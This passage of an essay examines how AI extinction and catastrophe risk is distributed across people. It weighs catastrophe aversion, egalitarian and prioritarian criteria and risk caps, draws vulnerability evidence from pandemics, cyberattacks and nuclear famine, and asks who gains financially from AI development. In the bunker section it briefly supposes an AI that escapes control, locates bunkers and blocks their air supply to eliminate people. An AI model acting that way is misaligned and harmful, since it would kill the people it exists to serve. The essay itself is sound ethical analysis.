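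Gajdos and colleagues give another example, in which five passengers face two possible plans. Each passenger's risk is the same under both plans, and so is the chance of each death toll. But under the first plan, only one passenger risks dying alone, with a chance of 1/4, while under the second, two passengers do, with a chance of 1/8 each. Gajdos and colleagues think a society may reasonably prefer the first plan, because people care whether they die alone. An earlier approach, from *Equity Considerations in Public Risks Evaluation* (1989) by the mathematicians Peter Fishburn and Philip Straffin, cannot express this preference if it uses only individual risks and the chance of each death toll. Gajdos and colleagues replaced its key condition with a weaker one, so that a planner can also consider how likely each person is to die with any given number of others.

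Extinction would leave nobody to die alone and nobody bereaved, but the case for sharing a fate does not extend that far. Gajdos and colleagues say it is reasonable to prefer dying with some others to dying alone, but only if the number of others who die is not substantial. Schelling's family example has a similar limit. The parents want to spare one another grief, but relatives, friends and a whole society remain outside the plane.

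### Are people averse to catastrophe?

If most people strongly disliked bunched deaths, planners would have a democratic reason to reject D. Hammerton and colleagues (1982), in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, tested this with a choice between the certain death of one unidentified person in a group and an independent risk to each member. With a group of 100, this is the choice between B and C on a larger scale. Of 118 people, 100 approved of the certain death, which fixed the number of deaths at one. When Keller and Sarin later repeated the experiment, 42 of 53 people chose the independent risks instead.

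Rheinberger and Treich found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it. Their table lists 19 results from studies of decisions about lives. In 13, people accepted catastrophe, meaning that they preferred the option with the wider spread of possible death tolls. In three they were averse to it, and three were mixed. In a 1995 study of the London Underground, 20% of 222 people agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, and 67% thought the separate accidents were worse.

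Some of these answers may have little to do with catastrophe. Keller and Sarin also asked people to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. An equal dose would leave everyone with a 10% risk of death. Giving all the serum to the 50 northerners would leave them with a 5% risk and the 50 southerners with 15%. All but one of the 53 people chose the equal dose. Rheinberger and Treich count this as acceptance of catastrophe because the equal dose has a wider spread of possible death tolls. But the variance is 9 with the equal dose and 8.75 without it, and hardly anyone would notice the difference. People were almost certainly choosing fairness. When Keller and Sarin asked them which option was fairer, their answers matched their choices almost perfectly.

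Answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's problem about a disease that threatens 600 people, 72% preferred saving 200 for certain to a gamble. When the same options were described in terms of deaths, 78% preferred the gamble. James Druckman later described the options in terms of both lives saved and deaths, and 43% chose the certain option. The kind of hazard seems to matter too, since people were averse to catastrophe in a study of nuclear accidents but accepted it in a study of road accidents.

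We can learn little about extinction from these surveys, because the choices were hypothetical, most involved fewer than 1,000 people, and the participants were mainly Americans and Europeans. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths with the certain death of 200 people. The expected toll is 200 either way. He thought preventing the rare disaster should take priority, because losing most of a country's population would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people, but he feared that people would give it less priority. Psychologists have found that people become less sensitive to each further death as the toll rises. This may explain the survey results, but it doesn't justify people's choices, because being unable to feel the difference between one million deaths and eight billion doesn't show that the difference is unimportant.

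### What equality alone would recommend

Extinction risk would fully satisfy a standard that required only equality because, like policy D, it gives everyone the same chances beforehand and the same outcome afterwards. It would still satisfy the standard if the danger grew, even to certainty. Strictly applied, the standard would rank the certain death of all four people above policy A, in which Anna dies and three people live.

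Derek Parfit named this the levelling-down objection in the 1990s. One can always remove an inequality by making the better-off worse off, even if nobody gains. If equality is good in itself, killing the other three would be an improvement in at least one respect, but critics think it would be no improvement at all. Egalitarians such as Larry Temkin reply that equality is only one value among several, so the deaths would remove an unfairness, but the loss of three lives would matter far more. Both sides can condemn extinction risk, but they need a standard that includes more than equality to do so.

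Keeney's example is not a case of levelling down, because the person whose risk falls from 0.2 to 0.1 is better off. Extinction risk, however, is equal because developers face the same danger as bystanders, which doesn't make the bystanders any safer. In the same way, if an incinerator's owner moved in next door to it, the neighbours would breathe the same smoke as before.

A more careful case for D comes from the economist Marc Fleurbaey (2009), who in *Assessing risky social situations* defends a criterion that penalises unequal outcomes but also takes account of how well people fare. For each possible outcome, the planner finds the level of well-being that would be just as good if everyone had it, and then averages those levels. Count life as 1 and death as 0, and suppose the planner takes square roots to reflect a dislike of inequality. If one person in four dies, the average of the square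 roots is 0.75, and squaring it gives 0.5625, which is the score of A and B. Policy C scores about 0.61 and D scores 0.75.

D therefore ranks first under a serious theory of social welfare, because each person has the same chance of survival as in B or C, and no outcome leaves some dead while others live. But its score falls as the danger grows. If the chance that all four die rises to 1/2, D scores 0.5, less than any of the others. So people can think shared risks are fairer than concentrated ones without approving of a large shared risk.

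### Priority for the worse off

Parfit's own alternative was to give priority to the worse off. A benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is, but the planner does not compare people with one another, so making the better-off worse off achieves nothing. A simple version of the rule adds up the square roots of everyone's survival chances. Policy A then scores 3, and B, C and D each score about 3.46. If all four people had a 1/2 chance of death, the total would be 2.83, and if all were certain to die, it would be 0. This solves the levelling-down problem because a greater danger always scores worse, however equally people share it.

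*The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction* (Adler, Hammitt and Treich, 2012) compared standard cost-benefit analysis with three common welfare rules, two of which give priority to the worse off. None was averse to catastrophe, meaning that none counted it as worse for everyone to die at once. All of them add up a value for each person separately, so the total is the same whether someone dies alone or along with everyone else. By these methods, a 3% risk of extinction is as bad as an independent 3% risk of death for each of eight billion people, which would kill about 240 million and leave the rest alive.

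Adler and colleagues found that a planner can build in catastrophe aversion by adding up everyone's well-being in each outcome and then giving extra weight to the worst totals. This approach has considerable drawbacks. According to Rheinberger and Treich, such rules do not account for ex ante inequality, so they rank the lottery no higher than the death of a named person. They can also lead a planner to choose an option that puts everyone at greater risk. Suppose the chance that all four die under D fell from 25% to 24%. Each person would then be safer under D than under the lottery, yet a sufficiently catastrophe-averse planner would still choose the lottery.

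That looks wrong for four people in a boat, but less wrong for the whole of humanity, because more would be lost than the lives of those who died. Future children would never be born, and nobody would be left to continue what people had begun. Rheinberger and Treich mention that the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner tried to price the prevention of extinction in 2100. He multiplied 12 billion people by $28 million each, a figure he had inflated to reflect the horror of extinction, and got $336 quadrillion. Others objected that even this was much too small, but a higher price per person would still value extinction as a very large number of separate deaths.

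### An absolute limit on imposed risk

Another response is to cap the risk that anyone may impose on another person, regardless of how many others share it. Some regulators already set a maximum tolerable chance of death for an individual, which also promotes equality because everyone gets at least that level of protection. An extinction risk of 3% over 75 years is about 4 in 10,000 a year. If the limit were 1 in 10,000 a year, that risk would be four times too high, even though the developers ran it too.

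A limit on each individual's risk may still be too lax when everyone is exposed. An extinction risk that stayed at 1 in 10,000 a year would add up to about 0.75% over the same 75 years. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000) makes this point about a much smaller risk. Physicists had put an upper bound of 2 in 100 million on the chance that an experiment would cause a global catastrophe, which is roughly an American's yearly risk of dying in a shark attack. Most people ignore a personal risk of that size. But across the six billion people then alive, it amounts to 120 expected deaths, and the paper argues that nobody would accept an experiment certain to kill that many. Defenders of such a risk would have to show that the expected number of deaths was well below one before calling it negligible.

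Several European countries also limit how often accidents of a given size may happen. A catastrophe-averse regulator requires an accident with ten times as many deaths to be more than ten times as rare. Rheinberger and Treich complain that such limits lack a sound theoretical basis, and it would be rash to extend limits designed for chemical plants to the death of everyone. Suppose a regulator tolerated accidents with ten or more deaths once in 1,000 years and lowered the limit only in proportion to the toll. An accident that killed eight billion people would then be tolerated about once in 800 billion years. Hardly anyone could show that a new technology met that standard, so the limit would amount to a ban.

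Environmental justice advocates already accept much of this. Their concern for people who face several hazards at once fits the idea of priority, and Adler and colleagues connect environmental justice with giving more weight to people whose risk is already high. Officials applying the American test also had to consider whether an effect was high, as well as whether it was disproportionate, so even the official standard was never about equality alone. The movement also rejected levelling down, since it sought to end hazards rather than spread them evenly. In 1991, delegates to the First National People of Color Environmental Leadership Summit in Washington adopted principles that called for universal protection from toxic and nuclear hazards and for an end to the production of toxins, hazardous wastes and radioactive materials, which comes close to an absolute limit of zero.

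Catastrophe aversion has no obvious place among the movement's four demands. A large extinction risk violates the demand for a minimum of safety, but that demand does not explain why a risk of everyone dying together should be worse than the same individual risk spread over unconnected accidents. Anyone who believes it is worse needs other grounds, such as the loss of future generations.

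## Who would suffer most in an AI catastrophe that some people survive?

Everyone faces the same chance of extinction, but AI might also cause a catastrophe that leaves survivors, and some people would be much more likely to survive it than others. A person's total risk depends on how likely each kind of event is and on how deadly a survivable catastrophe would be for people in a similar position.

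### Adding the two risks together

Write *E* for the chance of extinction over some period, *S* for the chance of a survivable catastrophe, and *d* for the share of a person's group that would die in a survivable catastrophe. If no more than one of the two events happens, that person's risk of death is

*E* + *S* × *d*.

The table applies this to a vulnerable group and a protected group. In a survivable catastrophe, 30% of the vulnerable group and 5% of the protected group would die. All the numbers are invented.

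| | Chance of extinction | Chance of survivable catastrophe | Risk in the vulnerable group | Risk in the protected group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 2% | 8% | 4.4% | 2.4% | 1.83 |
| Case 2 | 8% | 2% | 8.6% | 8.1% | 1.06 |

In case 1, the vulnerable group's risk is 2% + 8% × 30% = 4.4%. Extinction accounts for less than half of that, so the difference in death rates between the groups in a survivable catastrophe matters a lot. In case 2, extinction accounts for 93% of the vulnerable group's risk, and the two groups' risks are nearly equal. They are exactly equal only if a survivable catastrophe is impossible or would kill the same share of both groups. With death rates of 30% and 5%, the vulnerable group's risk is less than 1.1 times the other group's only when extinction is at least about two and a half times as likely as a survivable catastrophe.

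The difference in risk between two groups can be large even when the ratio is close to 1. In case 2, the vulnerable group's risk is higher by 50 in 10,000 (half a percentage point), compared with a difference of 3 in 10,000 between the imaginary incinerator town and the rest of its county.

Published estimates don't supply the real values of *E* and *S*. The expert panel surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave chances of catastrophe for 24 separate risks, but these overlap, so they can't be added up. The estimates also depend heavily on how catastrophe is defined. The panel's figure for dangerous AI capabilities was 21.5%, but Saeri and colleagues report that forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030.

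There is still some reason to think *S* is larger than *E*, since most routes to catastrophe would probably leave survivors who could rebuild. Grey and Segerie mention an argument that a collapse from which humanity never recovers is possible but extremely unlikely. Someone who thinks loss of control is by far the most likely route may reasonably disagree and expect something closer to case 2.

The death rate *d* is an average over different kinds of disaster, and a group's death rate may be high in one and low in another. Suppose a pandemic and a war are equally likely. The pandemic would kill 30% of the poor and 5% of the rich, while the war would kill 5% of the poor and 30% of the rich. Both groups then face an average death rate of 17.5%, so their risks are equal beforehand, even though either disaster would kill them at very different rates. Whether the poor face more danger overall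 depends on how likely each disaster is and how deadly it would be for each group.

### What experts think about vulnerability

Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to rate how vulnerable seven kinds of actor are to each AI risk, from 1 to 5. AI users and "affected stakeholders", meaning members of the public, consumers and employees subject to AI decisions, got median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Developers typically got 3 or 4. Companies that provide computing power, cloud services and data got 2 for most risks.

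These ratings, which seem to show that ordinary people would suffer most, combine very different harms. Developers scored as high as they did because of lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputation, all of which a company can recover from. Infrastructure companies mostly scored low, but the panel did not think them well insulated from weapons and cyberattacks or from dangerous AI capabilities, the two risks it considered most likely to cause a catastrophe.

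The survey compared economic roles, so it gives no ratings for countries or income groups. A farmer in Malawi and a pensioner in Geneva both count as affected stakeholders. The panel also rated 14 economic sectors and found information, finance and national security the most vulnerable. Agriculture and manufacturing scored lower because they use less AI. By that measure, a country of small farmers looks safer than a financial centre. That is plausible for fraud but not for a pandemic, because a virus infects people whether or not they use AI.

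The panel's 272 experts came from 37 countries, but 79% were from Europe or North America. About 57 were from Africa, Asia, Latin America or Oceania, where most people live. The best evidence on differences between rich and poor countries comes from past disasters and models of future ones, none of them caused by AI.

### Pandemics

Murray, Lopez and colleagues (2006), in *Estimation of potential global pandemic influenza mortality*, studied the influenza pandemic of 1918–20 in countries that kept good death records. Excess mortality, the number of deaths above what one would expect in normal years, varied more than 30-fold between these countries, and income per head explained much of the variation. The researchers used the relation between deaths, income and latitude to estimate that a similar pandemic in 2004 would have killed about 62 million people, 96% of them in the developing world.

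About four fifths of the world's people lived in developing countries in 2004, so a person there would have been about six times as likely to die as a person in a rich country. The invented death rates of 30% and 5% have the same ratio. But the model implies that the death rate in rich countries would be a third of what it was in 1918, which the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson called "perhaps a rather optimistic conclusion", as CIDRAP reported in *Study: 1918-like pandemic now would kill 62 million*. If their death rate were the same as in 1918, the ratio would be about two.

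COVID-19 also killed people in poorer countries at about twice the rate of people in richer ones. *Global Excess Mortality during COVID-19 Pandemic*, which combines 20 studies of 79 countries, found 136 excess deaths per 100,000 people in developing countries and 68 in developed ones. At that ratio, the death rates in case 1 might be 30% and 15%, and the total risks would be 4.4% and 3.2%.

The very poorest countries do not fit this pattern. Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022), in *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, estimated 14.83 million excess deaths worldwide in 2020 and 2021, 2.74 times the COVID deaths governments reported. According to PAHO's *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, lower-middle-income countries had 53% of the excess deaths, upper-middle-income countries 28%, high-income countries 15% and low-income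 countries only 4%. Nenoff, Habershon and colleagues (2026), in *Mortality risk during the COVID-19 pandemic is shaped by human development*, found that excess mortality was highest in upper-middle-income countries and lower in richer and poorer ones.

Part of this may be because many deaths went uncounted. Only 6 of the 47 countries in the World Health Organization's Africa region had national monthly death figures, so statisticians had to estimate the rest from data such as reported cases, temperature and rates of heart disease. Combining the studies gives an excess of 35 deaths per 100,000 for Africa, with a margin of error from 42 fewer deaths than normal to 113 more. In Europe, where nearly every country has good records, *Comparison of Vaccination and Booster Rates and Their Impact on Excess Mortality* found that poorer countries lost more people. The correlation with income was strong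 among the poorer countries and weaker among the richer ones, so extra money may help less once a country is well off.

Poor countries had an advantage against COVID because it mostly killed old people, and they have few of them. Msemburi and colleagues compare Iran and Germany, which both had about 83 million people in 2019. Almost 2.5 times as many people died in Germany that year, mainly because its population was much older. A pathogen that also killed the young, as the 1918 influenza did, would remove this advantage. COVID may therefore understate how badly poor countries would do in a pandemic that someone designed to kill.

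Rich countries reported more COVID-19 cases, partly because they tested more. *Global trends in COVID-19 incidence and case fatality rates (2019–2023)* suggests that the virus reached them early because their people travel more, but that they had the money and medical resources to bring deaths down. So they may have been safer because they were less vulnerable, despite being more exposed.

The clearest evidence about vulnerability comes from *Global Variability in Reported Mortality for Critical Illness*, which reviewed 226 studies of critically ill patients in the 2009 influenza pandemic. Their death rate in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia was double that in Australia, North America and Western Europe. The true difference was probably larger, because the comparison leaves out patients who died before reaching a hospital.

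Vaccines widened the gap. Excess deaths rose from 4.47 million in 2020 to 10.36 million in 2021, although vaccines were available for much of 2021. Msemburi and colleagues write that the virus spread through populous countries that had been less affected before, and that in many of them infections rose faster than health services could vaccinate people.

Nenoff and colleagues conclude that broad features of a country's economy and population explain COVID deaths better than conventional measures of preparedness, which score countries on such things as laboratories and disease surveillance. They compressed hundreds of development indicators into ten numbers for each country. With these and a few other variables, such as reported cases, their model accounted for about half the variation in excess mortality. This is a correlation, and doesn't prove that changing any of these conditions would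 have saved lives.

All of these pandemics were small compared with the catastrophes that worry AI researchers. COVID killed about 0.2% of the world's people in two years and the 1918 influenza about 1%, far below Grey and Segerie's threshold of 10%. A much deadlier disease could overwhelm hospitals in rich countries too, and intensive care would then save few people anywhere. Rich countries would still have larger stocks of food, more people who can work from home and earlier access to any vaccine. The difference in death rates between rich and poor countries would probably narrow as the disease grew deadlier, but we can't tell how fast from past pandemics. An attacker might also well choose to release the pathogen in a rich city.

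### Attacks on infrastructure

A cyberattack that cut off electricity, payments or water would probably hurt rich countries more at first. A family on the twentieth floor needs electricity to get water, keep food cold and buy more food, while a farming family with a well and stored maize may notice little for weeks. The panel's ratings support this, since the sectors it judged most vulnerable are larger in rich economies. Rich countries are also more likely targets, because attackers have more money, secrets and military advantage to gain there.

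The order could reverse if the failure lasted, because rich countries have more generators, fuel reserves and engineers and can restore services sooner. Many poor people also live in cities, buy their food and pay for it by mobile phone. A long power cut can kill patients in a hospital that has one generator and no money for diesel, even if nobody attacked the hospital itself.

Trade can also spread the damage to countries that nobody attacked. If a country imports most of its grain, an attack on foreign ports or banks could leave its people hungry even if its own computers still worked. Those people would be highly vulnerable to the attack's effects despite having almost no exposure to the attack itself.

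The evidence on who would suffer most is much weaker for cyberattacks than for pandemics. No cyberattack has left a whole country without power for months, so nobody can compare death rates by income. Short power cuts are a poor guide because people get through them on stored food and fuel, and help arrives from places that still have electricity.

### Nuclear war and famine

If autonomous weapons drew nuclear powers into a war, most of the first deaths would be in the countries that fought it. Many more people would probably die later of hunger. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that changes in ultraviolet light after a nuclear war could cause more than 75,000 extra deaths in some cases, but treats this as small compared with the toll from explosions and famine. It cites crop modelling from 2022, which found that 260 million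 to 5.3 billion people could lack enough food two years after the war.

The modellers assumed that burning cities would send soot high into the atmosphere, where it would spread around the world and block sunlight. They used a climate model to calculate the cooling, then put the results into models of crops and fisheries. They then worked out how much food each country would have in the second year, after people had eaten their stored food and countries had stopped exporting. In the results below, people eat half of the grain normally fed to animals.

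| Scenario | Soot, million tonnes | Killed by the weapons | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan, 100 weapons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India–Pakistan, 500 weapons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, its allies and Russia, 4,400 weapons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

Hunger threatens nine to fifteen times as many people as the weapons kill, and most of them live in countries that took no part in the war. They are not always poor, because cooling does the most damage at middle and high northern latitudes, where many rich countries are. If no food crossed any border, a war between two poorer countries could starve more Americans than Indians. In the second scenario, the food available falls by 79% in the United States, 82% in China and 89% in Russia, but by 18% in India and 16% in Pakistan. The figures for India and Pakistan leave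 out what the bombs would do to their farms and roads.

Whether trade continued would matter a great deal. If it did, Americans could buy food abroad, and people in poor countries would have to compete with them for it. If it stopped, countries in Africa and the Middle East that depend on imports would suffer severely, since Russia and the United States are major exporters and would have little left to sell. In either case, poor people in these countries could find food too expensive or unavailable.

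The modellers also found that if countries shared all their food equally, there would be enough for everyone in the second scenario, provided that people ate all the crops now fed to animals and wasted nothing at home. So the same war might cause anywhere from almost no famine deaths to 2.5 billion, depending on what people did with the remaining food. Equal sharing seems unlikely, given that between 720 and 811 million people were undernourished in 2020, when the world produced more than enough food for all.

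The largest war would leave much less room for choice, because food supplies would fall by 77% worldwide. In most countries, fewer than a quarter of people could survive to the end of the second year. In this scenario the bombs fall on the United States, Russia, China, Japan, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, so most of the direct deaths would be in rich or powerful countries.

These figures are a better guide to how a famine might spread than to who would die. They use food and population data from 2010, when the countries in the model had 6.7 billion people. The amount of soot depends heavily on how cities burn. The modellers left out radioactive contamination and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would make the famine worse. They also left out hardier crops and foods that grow without much light, such as mushrooms, which would help. They assumed that each country would share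 out its own food to keep as many people alive as possible. Rich people in a hungry country would probably get more food than the modellers assumed, and poor people less.

### Losing work and political power

AI might also impoverish people gradually. Systems that do office work threaten office workers first, and rich countries have more office workers. But households in those countries also have more savings, and their governments have more tax revenue to fund larger unemployment benefits. A call-centre worker in a country without unemployment insurance may support several relatives on one wage, so the family could go hungry within weeks if that worker loses the job. As with infrastructure, people in poor countries may be more vulnerable even if they are less exposed.

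Political power is harder to measure. Saeri and colleagues cite an argument that ordinary people have bargaining power because their labour, thought and consent are needed. If AI systems did the work, a strike would cost an employer nothing, and a government that got its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to keep voters content. The panel agreed that AI users are extremely vulnerable to this concentration of power. Even if governments and companies took practical and affordable precautions, the panel estimated an 11% chance that the concentration of power would reach a catastrophic level by 2030, and the same chance for rising inequality and unemployment.

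People in countries without large AI companies would probably have less protection. An American who loses work to an AI system can vote for politicians with the power to tax or regulate the company that built it, but the company may be able to ignore the government of a Kenyan who loses work to the same system. But people who grow most of their own food depend less on wages and would lose less at first, as long as nobody wanted their land.

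The formula for combined risk, *E* + *S* × *d*, leaves out nearly all of this because it counts only deaths. A population could lose its income, its vote and its ability to resist while its death rate hardly changed, and someone who compared groups by the formula alone would conclude that the catastrophe had hurt almost nobody.

### Islands and other refuges

Distance from other people can protect a country even if it isn't rich. According to *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic*, fewer people than expected died in Iceland, Australia, Singapore, New Zealand and Taiwan in 2020 and 2021. Bolivia, at the other extreme, had about 735 excess deaths per 100,000 people. The five safest places are all islands, but they are also all rich, so the comparison can't show which advantage mattered more.

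Neither wealth nor being an island seems enough to explain the results. Indonesia is made up of islands but had about a million excess deaths. Mongolia is landlocked and much poorer than Iceland, yet Msemburi and colleagues list it among the countries with little transmission and low excess mortality in 2020. Keeping the virus out probably mattered more than being an island, although islands can do it more easily. A poor, remote country could do well if it acted early and could manage without the ships and aircraft that bring its fuel and medicine.

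Australia and New Zealand also do unusually well in the famine modelling. Australia could probably feed its people even after the largest war. Wheat would supply almost half of their calories once trade stopped, and in the crop model Australian wheat grows as well as before or only slightly worse. These two rich countries are therefore among the safest in both a pandemic and a nuclear famine. But the modellers expect refugees from Asia and elsewhere to try to reach them, so the number of people they saved would depend partly on whom they let in.

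### Private bunkers

A bunker shelters one household or a small group, and its value depends on how long the danger lasts. It might work well during a power grid failure, when the owners would need water, food, fuel and some way to keep other people out for a few months. All of these are easy to buy in advance.

In a pandemic, bunker owners would also have to get inside before anyone in their group was infected. A disease that spread for weeks before causing symptoms could come in with them, and every doctor, guard or technician they brought would be another person who might carry it. They would have to stay inside until the disease had died out or a vaccine was ready.

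A nuclear famine would last much longer, because the cooling would continue for about ten years. One person needs about 200 kilograms of grain a year to get 1,911 calories a day, which the modellers took as the minimum. Fifty people would need about 100 tonnes for ten years. A very rich person could store that much, but few households could, and grain alone does not provide a healthy diet.

Loss of control over AI is the hardest case. If the system damaged power grids or markets without targeting people, a bunker might work as well as it does in any other power cut. If the system's goal were to eliminate people, a bunker would probably only delay their deaths. The system could find bunkers through records from builders, suppliers and satellites, then block the air supply or wait. It might also have changed the land and the climate so much that nobody could live outside again. Owners would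 be even more vulnerable if their locks and ventilation ran on networked computers.

A bunker also wouldn't help much against a gradual loss of livelihood and power, because no single event would mark the time to go inside. Its owners' wealth would protect them longer than the bunker would, but only while courts and police still enforced their claim to it.

Bunkers therefore help mostly in survivable catastrophes and do least against the dangers most likely to cause extinction. In the formula, they lower *d* for people who can afford them and usually leave *E* almost unchanged, which increases the difference between groups.

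A refuge that did work against an otherwise total catastrophe would make the risk of death unequal without increasing anyone's risk. Suppose there is a 2% chance of an event that would kill everyone, and that a refuge for a few hundred people would survive half of such events. The chance of extinction falls to 1%, and the other 1% becomes a catastrophe that only the people in the refuge survive. The risk for everyone outside remains 1% + 1% = 2%, while the risk for those inside falls to 1%. The ratio of the outside group's risk to the inside group's therefore rises from 1 to 2.

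Closing the refuge to restore equality would be a clear case of levelling down, and it would remove humanity's chance of continuing. Sharing out the places differently would be fairer. A worldwide lottery would give everyone the same tiny chance of getting in, though the refuge would need some people with particular skills. Places in a private bunker, by contrast, go to the people who paid for it and the staff they need to run it.

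## Who gains from running the risk?

Human extinction would kill an AI developer's shareholders along with people who have never used a computer. If it never happens, the shareholders will have gained far more from the risk. Since both groups bear the danger, the only part of Keeney's complaint that still applies is the part about benefits, that some people get a great deal in return for the risk and others get very little.

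### A shareholder and a farmer

In an example with invented numbers, a shareholder and a subsistence farmer are the same age, and each can expect to live another 40 years. AI development gives both a 3% chance of dying soon in human extinction, but improves their lives if all goes well. To compare gains and losses on one scale, we can measure the improvement as the number of extra years of ordinary life that would be just as good. That number is 10 for the shareholder and 0.4, or about five months, for the farmer.

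| | Without AI | With AI and a 3% risk | Change | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder | 40 years | 0.97 × 50 = 48.5 years | +8.5 | 20% |
| Farmer | 40 years | 0.97 × 40.4 = 39.2 years | −0.8 | 1% |

The last column is based on expected years of life. If a person has *L* years left and AI adds the equivalent of *g* years, a risk *x* leaves them better off on average only if (1 − *x*)(*L* + *g*) > *L*, so *x* must be less than *g*/(*L* + *g*). At any risk between 1% and 20%, AI development leaves the shareholder better off on average and the farmer worse off, although both have the same chance of dying.

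Dollar amounts can exaggerate the gap between what the shareholder and the farmer gain. If AI doubled the shareholder's income from $1 million to $2 million and the farmer's from $1,000 to $2,000, the shareholder would get a thousand times as much extra money but might hardly notice it, while the farmer could buy medicine, schooling and better seed. Economists often assume that doubling an income adds about the same well-being at any level. If so, the two would gain about equally, and the farmer would have no complaint. The complaint therefore depends on how much of AI's gains reaches people like the farmer.

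### Where the money has gone

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its accounts in October 2026 and sold shares to the public in November, so outsiders can see in some detail who profits from it. Its revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* gives $17 billion for the third quarter. The 2026 figures are less certain because auditors have to check the annual accounts in an American prospectus, but normally not the half-year and quarterly ones.

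Anthropic also reported a loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Most of this was an accounting effect. As the company's value rose, so did the cost on paper of notes that investors could convert into shares. The loss from running the business was $693 million. The rise in value that caused most of the reported loss also made the company's owners much richer.

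At the end of its first day on the stock exchange, Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion. According to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), its seven co-founders own about 10% of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price. That averages about $21 billion each. The sale also made thousands of employees millionaires. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares on offer for ordinary investors, according to Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026). Because the shares on offer made up only about 5% of the company, ordinary investors could buy at most about 1% of it.

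Much of the money Anthropic's customers pay goes to a few other large companies. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* lists commitments by Anthropic to buy at least $110 billion of cloud computing from Amazon, about $114.5 billion from Google and $44.9 billion from Microsoft over seven to ten years. All three have also invested in Anthropic, so they profit as both suppliers and shareholders.

Anthropic has said that it needs to concentrate control and capital in fewer hands to reduce AI's risks. If that is right, spreading ownership more widely might increase the danger for everyone, including the farmer. But Anthropic's own arrangements show that control can be separated from profits. Its founders direct a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, five times their part of the company's value.

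The customers who pay most are also large and mostly rich. More than half of the Fortune 500, the biggest American companies by revenue, each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in a year. Even within one rich country, big companies have taken up AI much faster than small ones. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites census figures showing that 42% of American companies with 250 or more employees used AI in August 2026, compared with 22% of all businesses in the country.

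Countries are divided in a similar way. Some researchers call the few wealthy countries with most of the advanced chips the "Compute North", and the countries that must rent computing power from them the "Compute South". Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries unless governments adopt new taxes. They point out that the leading developers are nearly all American or Chinese, and that people in poorer countries may have to make do with fewer and weaker AI agents. Their argument is based on who owns the technology, but a poor country could still gain a lot from technology it doesn't own, as many did from mobile phones. The size of the gains is also very uncertain. A White House report that Irwin and colleagues cite gives estimates of AI's effect on world output that range from 1% to 45%.

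Poorer countries also supply many of the minerals and much of the labour used to make AI. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice*, Sahebi and Formosa (2025) see a real risk that these countries' citizens will still miss out on the benefits. In that case, the farmer's country would have helped build the technology and would also share its danger.

### The gains that accounts leave out

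Company accounts record what customers pay, which may be far less than the service is worth to them. ChatGPT had around 900 million weekly users in February 2026 but only a little over 50 million consumer subscribers, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026). That is about one subscriber for every eighteen users. By the summer ChatGPT had close to a billion weekly users, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026), and the total for all chatbots was probably higher.

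Consumer surplus is the value people get from something beyond the price they pay. If 850 million non-paying users would each have paid $5 a month rather than go without, their surplus is $51 billion a year, more than Anthropic earned from all its customers in the first nine months of 2026. Owners can therefore become extremely rich while users together gain even more.

Users with little money may also gain more than rich ones. *What ChatGPT Users Want* summarises a study by OpenAI and a Harvard economist, in which 28.3% of ChatGPT conversations were requests for guidance, 28.1% were about writing and 21.3% were requests for information. A free chatbot may give people who can't afford a lawyer or a doctor their first competent advice on a contract or a child's fever, while rich people can already call a professional.

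AI users got something close to a subsidy from investors while developers were competing for customers. Anthropic's revenue covered only about 36% of its running costs, including research, in 2025, and shareholders' money covered the rest. In the first half of 2026, revenue covered about 96%. Users may lose this benefit once investors want profits.

Even so, a large total isn't an adequate answer to the farmer, because each person runs the risk individually. In the example, each non-paying user gains $60 a year, and about seven in eight people don't use ChatGPT in a given week. Sahebi and Formosa draw on the capabilities approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who judge a society by what people can actually do and be. The same resource can improve one life much more than another. A chatbot, for instance, is of little use to a farmer who has no reliable electricity or whose language it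 handles badly.

AI could help people who never use it, through better seeds, weather forecasts or cheaper vaccines, but it matters when that help arrives. Irwin and colleagues note that real wages in Britain stagnated from about 1790 to 1830 while output per worker rose quickly, which economic historians call Engels' Pause. Later generations gained enormously from industrial machinery, but a weaver who was 30 when the pause began would have been 70 by the time it ended.

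### Bostrom's operation

The prospect of better medicine is the strongest reason to think that the poor and the sick have the most to gain. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to a dangerous operation for a disease that is fatal if untreated. Refusing the operation is not safe either, because about 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that shared its makers' aims might cure diseases and reverse ageing.

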